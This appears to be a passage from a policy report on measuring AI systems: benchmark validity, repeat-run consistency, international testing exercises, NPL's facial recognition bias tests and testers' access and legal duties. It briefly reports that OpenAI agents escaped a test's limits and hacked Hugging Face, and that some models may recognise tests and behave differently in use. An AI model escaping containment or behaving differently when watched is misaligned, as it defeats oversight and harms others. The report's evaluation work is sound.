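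The firm's test is precise and repeatable, but it lacks construct validity. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that AI capabilities pose the same problem. A tester can measure a person's height directly, but has to infer a model's skill at mathematical reasoning from its answers. Two useful checks are whether several tests of the same skill agree with one another and whether the scores are uncorrelated with things that should be unrelated to that skill.

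In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues from Oxford, AISI and other institutions examined how well the designers of AI benchmarks deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They searched these for mentions of both benchmarks and language models, used an AI model to discard irrelevant papers, and had 29 expert reviewers read the rest. That left 445 papers, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark, and the reviewers answered 21 questions about each.

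Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about what makes a model "harmless". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

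Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is a poor guide to its performance with less convenient numbers. They also judge GSM8K, a popular set of school-level maths word problems, to be generally valid as a test of school maths. It is a weaker basis for claims about logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that some of them were trained on the originals.

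The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that AI companies and assurance firms developed for their own use. It also records what designers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody defended its validity in print. When a second reviewer repeated the work on 46 papers, agreement between reviewers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

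NPL's metrologists know how to supply the missing uncertainty estimates, but they have no special skill in deciding what "harmless" means.

### The social scientists' remedy

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should learn from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years trying to measure concepts like democracy and media bias. These concepts cannot be observed directly, and people define them differently.

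Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, adapt a four-level method. Researchers start with a broad idea in all its meanings, then choose an explicit definition and connect it to things an observer could see. Next, they build an instrument, such as a guide for people marking a chatbot's answers, and use it to collect measurements.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The definition might list particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and markers would count how often each appears in a system's output. Disabled people might then point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which they find demeaning. Checking whether the markers agree with one another would not reveal the gap, because they could agree perfectly while using an incomplete list.

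Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a test of it, without first defining it precisely. They cite two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose designers gave paid online workers only a loose definition of a stereotype, which left the workers to rely on their own. They also note that some models score higher on maths problems when the numbers involved appeared more often in the training data, so the scores partly reflect familiarity rather than reasoning.

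They argue from examples and report no experiment in which a test built this way predicted anything better than an ordinary one. They also concede that getting the field to adopt the method would take a lot of work. However, somebody has to choose a definition for every test. If nobody does so openly, whoever writes the marking guide chooses it alone, and tenants or patients have no chance to object.

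### What this means for methods from physical measurement

A measurement protocol would improve matters because it starts with an exact measurand, the quantity to be measured. However, a measurand such as "the proportion of exam questions answered correctly" can be exact and still be the wrong one. Thermometer makers can rely on physics to explain why a metal always melts at the same temperature, but no comparable theory connects exam answers with good housing advice. The plus or minus figure covers only errors in measuring the chosen quantity, so it would not reflect a mistake in choosing it.

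The problem hardly arises for narrow claims. A supplier who claims only that its software caught 90% of last year's urgent requests, such as gas leaks, is reporting a count. Claims that a chatbot gives good advice or that an agent is safe are much harder to support. For example, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, agents could complete a task and still mishandle data along the way, which a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed.

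Physical scientists have faced a similar problem with octane numbers, which are useful to drivers only because they predict how a fuel will behave in their cars. Laboratories use two procedures, one with milder running conditions and one with harsher, because a single number did not predict a fuel's behaviour well enough under both. NPL could judge a chatbot protocol similarly, by whether its scores predict something that tenants or landlords care about. It would need their help to decide what that is.

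### Right once and right every time

A chatbot that gives different answers to the same question may be working as intended, unlike a thermometer that gives different readings for the same bath of water. A tester therefore has to measure the variation in the chatbot's results as well as the average.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google did this with 544 questions they wrote, which most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Eighteen leading models each answered every question six times, without web search or other tools.

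On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. On this measure the five averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was outside the top five, was about 7 points behind Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when it had to be right every time.

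The stricter figure is bound to be lower, since one wrong answer in 16 counts as a failure. The spread of the errors is more informative. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have produced 16 correct answers only 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. A tester can find that kind of fault by asking each question once, but could easily miss a fault that appears one time in six. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

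Small changes to a question also affected whether models answered it correctly. A model that failed one question in a group of similar questions was only slightly more likely to fail the others. When one of the 12 best models had any trouble with a group, it was usually with just one question. A correct answer to one tenant's question about a broken boiler is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another tenant's version correctly.

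About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A test with only written questions would miss these problems, which would matter to a landlord whose tenants send photographs of boiler displays.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had failed. Ordinary questions are probably easier, so the 86% does not estimate how consistent these models are in everyday use. The study also has no equivalent figure for people. Volunteers working without calculators or other aids got 91% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try, but they did not have to be right 16 times out of 16. One of Google's own models marked the answers, although a check with an Anthropic model found that only about 3% of those marked wrong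 might be defensible.

### When several countries ran the same tests

The Google researchers measured how much results vary within one laboratory. Metrologists also want to know whether different laboratories get consistent results. The best evidence comes from the International Network, a group of government institutes that has since published guidance on testing. It held joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The earlier exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), a study of the institutions that test AI, found no published record of an exercise after July 2025.

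In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes tested how safely two freely available models responded to risky requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that Singapore ran the tests in all ten, while Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Human markers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's.

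An AI model marked the same answers and disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of them in six of the ten languages, and on 19% in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the model under test gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. The AI marker accepted these answers because of the warning. A laboratory that relied on this marker would have overstated the models' safety, and a second laboratory using the same marker would have repeated the mistake. The published results come from a single run in each language, and Vij and colleagues recommend several.

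Nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, starting from the same settings and allowing ten attempts at each puzzle. On the easier set of 79, one model solved 45 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39.

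A laboratory that allowed only one attempt would therefore get a partly random list of the puzzles each model could solve. The total would be steadier. If each of those 45 puzzles had an even chance of being solved, the total would typically vary by about three puzzles, or 4 percentage points. One attempt could therefore be enough for a buyer comparing overall scores, but not for one who needs to know whether an agent can do a particular job. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which gives later testers a rough idea of how many attempts to run.

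Some changes made less difference than the institutes expected. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. The setting that controls the randomness of a model's output affected only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one in their analysis but Model F in their closing list of findings, so readers will need to check the data to find out which is correct.

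The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low. In separate tests on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI markers disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to AISI.

These exercises do not show how closely independent laboratories would agree. They were meant to improve methods, so the three institutes that tested hacking shared a starting point and divided the variations among themselves. They also tested only two models on those puzzles, and many of the margins of error were wide.

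### NPL's tests of police facial recognition

Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which weakens the results because they may behave well when tested but differently in use. Facial recognition software cannot recognise tests, and whether it has found the right person is a matter of fact. This makes it a good case for examining how far careful laboratory results apply outside the laboratory.

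The Home Office commissioned NPL to test the software that police use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software looks for similar faces among photographs of people taken in custody. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for the version police were using, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5.

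NPL had photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It made a database by combining some of these with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

When the software always returned its best match, that match was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But if the person is not in the database, the best match is somebody else. Police can reduce the risk of a false match by setting a threshold, a minimum similarity score that a photograph must reach before the software returns it.

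A high threshold prevents false matches but loses some true ones. At 0.9, the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and made no false matches. At 0.8, it found 99.0% but returned a false match in 2.7% of the searches for people who were not in it. At 0.7, the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. The results also differed greatly between groups.

| Group | People in the database found, threshold 0.9 | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.7 |
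|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software failed to find 13% of the Black people in the database, compared with 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people. NPL found that all these differences were statistically significant except the one between Asian and Black people's false match rates.

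The 9.9% rate for Black women is fairly uncertain, because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate under these conditions could be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far higher than the rate for White women.

This software's accuracy and bias depend on the threshold. The same was true of the live system NPL tested in 2023, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Computer Weekly reported that police could get equitable results from that system at a threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that NPL found a significant imbalance between ethnic groups at 0.58 and 0.56. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* explains that NPL later used the same method and photographs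 to test another company's live system. Police can therefore compare the two products fairly, and NPL hopes to make such comparisons possible for AI in general.

### How a real search differs from the test

Police search about 19 million custody photographs, more than 100 times as many as NPL used, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. In the 2023 test, the false match rate rose from one in 60,000 people to one in 6,000 when the watchlist grew from 1,000 names to 10,000. If false matches increased in the same proportion in the national database, a search at 0.8 for someone not in it would return about three strangers on average.

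The real number would be different, because the police database is unlikely to have equal numbers from each group. NPL also examined a case in which the people police search for have a similar demographic mix to the people they arrest. In that case, Black women were 9% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.7, although they account for about 1% of arrests in the six groups. That result still depends on NPL's balanced database, in which one photograph in six was of a Black woman.

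The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and showed the whole face, but a still from a doorbell camera at night may be much worse. NPL warns that police might need a different threshold for such pictures.

The largest gap is that NPL tested the software without the people who use it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the evaluation says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at any possible match, and that police treat it as intelligence, not evidence. The bias may do little harm if these reviewers reject nearly every false match, but if they tend to trust the software, police could investigate innocent people, who would disproportionately be Black or Asian. NPL's test was not meant to show which is closer to the truth.

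### What the Home Office and police did

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about two years after it commissioned the testing. By then it had bought a new algorithm, and independent testers had found that this algorithm could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The Home Office planned to trial it in police work early in 2026. Police reissued their training and guidance to remind users to check matches themselves, and the National Police Chiefs' Council updated its equality assessments. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate for an inspection, which it expected to begin before the end of March 2026.

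The Home Office said the software was more likely to return false matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and that at the setting police use, it finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In NPL's figures, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches varied sharply between groups. The limited circumstances therefore probably include ordinary police searches.

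Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold. The chiefs' council had ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the data protection regulator asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" about the bias.

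The software was also out of date. Cognitec had released several newer versions and said they were much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NPL had to test the old version because police were still using it.

This episode supports the case for measurement science in one respect. NPL measured a bias that the police could not otherwise have judged, and the Home Office has bought a replacement that can avoid it. But the measurements could not determine how many leads police should give up to protect innocent people from false matches. The police chiefs changed their minds about that within a month, and more precise figures would probably not have prevented the reversal.

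### A trial that included the people

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested software and its users together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by two radiologists, as usual, or through a process that used AI. The AI software marked suspicious areas and helped decide which scans needed a second radiologist.

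Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those not using it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

These figures reflect what the radiologists did with the software's output, including any warnings they ignored. NPL's facial recognition test has no equivalent figures for police officers.

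However, the trial's result applies to only one way of using the software. A hospital that wanted AI to clear some scans without a radiologist reading them would need new evidence. Trials like this are slow because researchers have to wait for missed cancers to appear, and a developer may release several new versions in that time. Few landlords or police forces could run such a trial for each AI system they buy.

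NPL could fill the gap in the facial recognition evidence more cheaply by giving trained officers search results for which it already knows the right answer and counting how often they accept a false match for each ethnic group. Together with the software's error rates, these counts would give a rough estimate, probably a low one, of how often a search points police to the wrong person.

### What would settle the question

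A proper comparison between laboratories would show whether AI tests can work as measurements in the way NPL hopes. An organiser could give eight laboratories the same version of a chatbot and the same protocol. Each laboratory would draw its own sample of questions, hire its own markers, and report a score with its uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organiser would then check whether the scores agreed within those uncertainties. Metrologists routinely run such comparisons, and the institutes that worked together in 2025 already have much of the equipment and software needed.

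Even close agreement would not show that the scores are useful. Researchers also need to test what Wallach and colleagues call predictive validity, which is whether a measurement predicts something outside the test that it should be related to. Fewer than a third of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared a benchmark with a more realistic setting. A better study would record the test scores of many chatbots before landlords started using them, then find out how many tenants got correct advice.

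Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers followed 20 landlords and found a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and results in service. The true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and at 0.1 the test would be nearly useless. With 50 landlords, the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.7.

Data on how AI systems perform in use is also hard to collect. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives a false alert rate for the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 that is far lower than NPL's 2023 test would suggest for either watchlist size. The test may have overstated this kind of error, or the police may count it differently. Police also cannot count the wanted people who walked past a camera without setting off an alert, so they can check NPL's results on false alerts but not on missed matches.

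The results of the two kinds of study would help the Centre decide where to start. If laboratories following the same protocol got very different scores, the Centre would have good reason to work on methods first. If the laboratories agreed but their scores did not predict how AI systems performed in service, making the same tests more precise would help little, and the Centre should start by finding out what the people who use AI need to know.

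## Whether testing is held back by missing methods or by missing access and legal duties

To find out whether test scores predict how well chatbots serve tenants, researchers would need suppliers to let them test the chatbots and landlords to share their records, and either could refuse. People who see such refusals as the main obstacle to AI testing expect little from better methods alone. The Centre for AI Measurement can write a protocol, but it can't make suppliers give testers access to their systems or make anyone carry out tests.

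### What an outside tester needs

Suppose the housing association hires an assurance firm to test its chatbot. The firm can learn a good deal by typing in questions as a tenant would. This is black-box access, where testers see only the inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access is anything in between. At present, a contract that promises "access" could mean any of these. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, testers and policymakers adopt the three terms.

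A thorough test usually takes more than a chat window.

| What the tester needs | What it helps to show | Why the supplier may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in a fixed version | Whether repeated tests examine the same thing | Keeping an old version running costs money, and sharing the internals risks theft |
| Settings and standing instructions | Whether the chatbot under test is the one tenants use | Rivals could copy them |
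| Logs of real conversations | What goes wrong in use, including rare errors | They contain tenants' personal details |
| Training data | Whether the model has already seen the test questions | It is a trade secret and may invite copyright claims |

Logs matter most for rare errors. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice about gas in one conversation in 500, a tester who holds 200 trial conversations has a one-in-three chance of seeing it at least once. The supplier's logs of 20,000 real conversations would contain about 40 cases. The tester would still need a sound way to find them, but no statistical technique could get as much information from the 200 trials.

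In other cases a good method makes up for poor access. A tester who cannot see the training data can use secret questions, as NIST does.

The supplier may not have everything the tester wants, because many chatbot suppliers rent their model from a larger developer, with which the housing association has no contract. Giving testers access also creates security risks, which RUSI (2026) sets out for different levels of access. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. RUSI nevertheless concludes that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. A supplier worried about a bad result can also cite security or confidentiality as a pretext, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the stated concern is real.

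### The evidence for missing methods

The UK government's 2025 roadmap listed slow progress on assurance techniques as one of four problems in the market. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic research project on AI in policing and justice, also told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that testing a general model such as a large language model could be "extremely challenging".

These complaints don't show that methods are the main obstacle, because the roadmap also listed assurers' difficulty in getting information and did not say which problem prevented the greater number of tests. Assurance firms, which the government consulted, also stand to gain from public money for new techniques.

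Tests where access was no problem provide better evidence. In the International Network's ten-language exercise, anyone could download the models under test, yet the AI marker still rated some harmful answers as acceptable. The Network's members, who include some of the best-connected testers in the world, have not settled how to test agents. More access would not have solved either problem.

### How AISI lost early access

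AISI's experience in autumn 2026 is the clearest evidence that missing access and legal duties hold testing back. AISI tests frontier models before release only if their developers agree. Leading companies promised this access at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but by the following year MPs were worried about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models, according to Computer Weekly. Still, Narayan said in an answer to Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models.

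In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

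On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises their story and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government made it "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

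The security argument has some merit, since a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But the delay also stopped an experienced ally from looking for dangers the US reviewers might miss. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI can test a model after its launch, but it can't then warn the developer before customers start using it.

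On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented by then.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The disruption probably lasted longer, because news that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 was already out by 9 September. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

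AISI had money and experience but still did not get access to the models, and a better protocol would not have helped. However, the episode concerned a few frontier models before release. An assurance firm can test a landlord's chatbot through the same chat window that tenants use, and the White House is unlikely to get involved.

### The argument over a British law

Parliament could require developers to give testers access to their systems, or require organisations to test the AI they use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published with the committee's report on 14 September 2026, explains that the UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly once someone deploys a system. Regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those they consider too dangerous. The committee called for an AI bill with stricter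 duties for riskier systems, prior approval for some of them, and a single regulator that could punish companies.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a statutory power to access models and of independent checks on developers' safety claims. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

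SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government promise of binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, and of a statutory footing for AISI. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), recounts that OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The government's deadline for responding to the human rights report has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

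In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" of international principles that would cover independent checks on AI, among other things. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham indicated that a dedicated British bill should come later.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further on 6 December, opposing mandatory independent testing of frontier models in an interview on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his warning that it would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost access to frontier models because of a legal step. Reynolds said that companies develop the most advanced models first in the US and later in China, and argued that no one country could solve the problem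 with its own law. He said Britain relies instead on oversight by sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

Reynolds's fear has some basis. In 2024, Apple and Meta held back AI features from the EU and blamed uncertainty about its digital rules, although they later launched many of those features there. But Reynolds was talking about Britain's ability to use frontier models, whereas AISI needs to test them before release. Britain lost that early access in September without passing any law, so supporters of a bill can fairly say that the voluntary arrangement is less reliable than he implied.

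They would find it harder to show that a law would have prevented the interruption. If a White House request had conflicted with a legal duty in Britain, Anthropic would probably have followed the White House and launched later in the UK. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction. An international agreement could avoid this conflict but would take longer. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that executives from Meta and Microsoft told MPs and peers in February that they favoured international regulation, though the delay may suit the companies.

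Reynolds's argument is weaker for organisations that use AI in Britain. Parliament has full authority over a British hospital or bank and could require it to have AI independently tested before relying on it for serious decisions. Some suppliers might refuse to cooperate, but they would lose customers. But the duty would fall on the user, and the human rights committee thinks the law already places too much responsibility on users and too little on developers.

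### Voluntary audits in the US and legal duties in the EU

The US has chosen voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what standards the auditors should apply. The accord therefore creates demand for audits before methods are agreed. It gives auditors no legal right of access, so much will depend on what the companies agree to show them.

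Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful new general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty, and it can demand access to a model to evaluate it, a power AISI lacks.

The Act also requires testing of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A maker that follows the official technical standards is generally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Lawmakers expected to need help with measurement, since the Act tells the Commission to work with metrology bodies and others to encourage new benchmarks and methods.

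Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. But the standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The postponement needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments, so a British firm selling to the EU would need to check which dates are in force.

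### Whether a duty needs an agreed test first

The EU's difficulties are an argument for developing methods before passing laws. Suppose Parliament required every housing chatbot to pass an independent accuracy test but did not specify the test. A supplier could choose a housing law exam, and its chatbot could score well but still give tenants poor advice. Once many suppliers had paid for that test, they would have a reason to resist a better one.

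This is a good argument against setting a pass mark too early. It is much weaker against a duty to provide access, because a law could require developers to give AISI each new frontier model two weeks before release without specifying how AISI should test it. Developers could also report serious incidents without an agreed benchmark.

Parliament could also leave the technical details until later. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow bill on frontier safety that delegates decisions about evaluation metrics and model access, so that officials can update them as AI changes. It also recommends making AISI independent without giving it regulatory powers, which the institute thinks would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body.

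A legal duty can also prompt testing with existing methods. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned the live facial recognition test that NPL published in 2023. NPL could measure the software's errors without seeing the training data.

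In that case, a general duty prompted the police to look for evidence, and a sound method largely made up for the missing access. This approach would be harder to repeat with a chatbot, because testers can count false matches much more easily than bad advice. The ruling also depended on someone taking the police to court, which few tenants could afford to do.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

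The Centre could learn a good deal by publishing a protocol and seeing who uses it without a new legal duty. Suppose it gave the protocol and some training to 200 organisations chosen at random from 400 that were considering similar software. If 20% of them commissioned a test within a year, compared with 10% of the others, the difference would be 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 7. That would be fairly good evidence that missing methods had held some of them back. With only 50 organisations in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

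Random selection matters because uptake might rise anyway, for example if insurers began to ask for test results. If uptake did not rise, the Centre would need to know why. The protocol might be too expensive, suppliers might have refused access, or buyers might have seen no reason to test.

Researchers could investigate this by asking assurance firms why they turned down or cut short each job in the past year. A firm might have lacked a sound method, failed to get the logs, or lost the client over price. The firms wouldn't know about buyers who never contacted them, so researchers would also have to ask organisations that use AI without an independent test why they didn't get one.

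Comparing buyers' use of two test protocols would help isolate the effect of access. One could need only a chat window, while the other also needed the supplier's logs. If the two cost about the same, and many buyers used the first but few managed to use the second, lack of access would be the more likely obstacle. If buyers used neither until a regulator or insurer required a test, the main problem would be that they had too little reason to pay for one.
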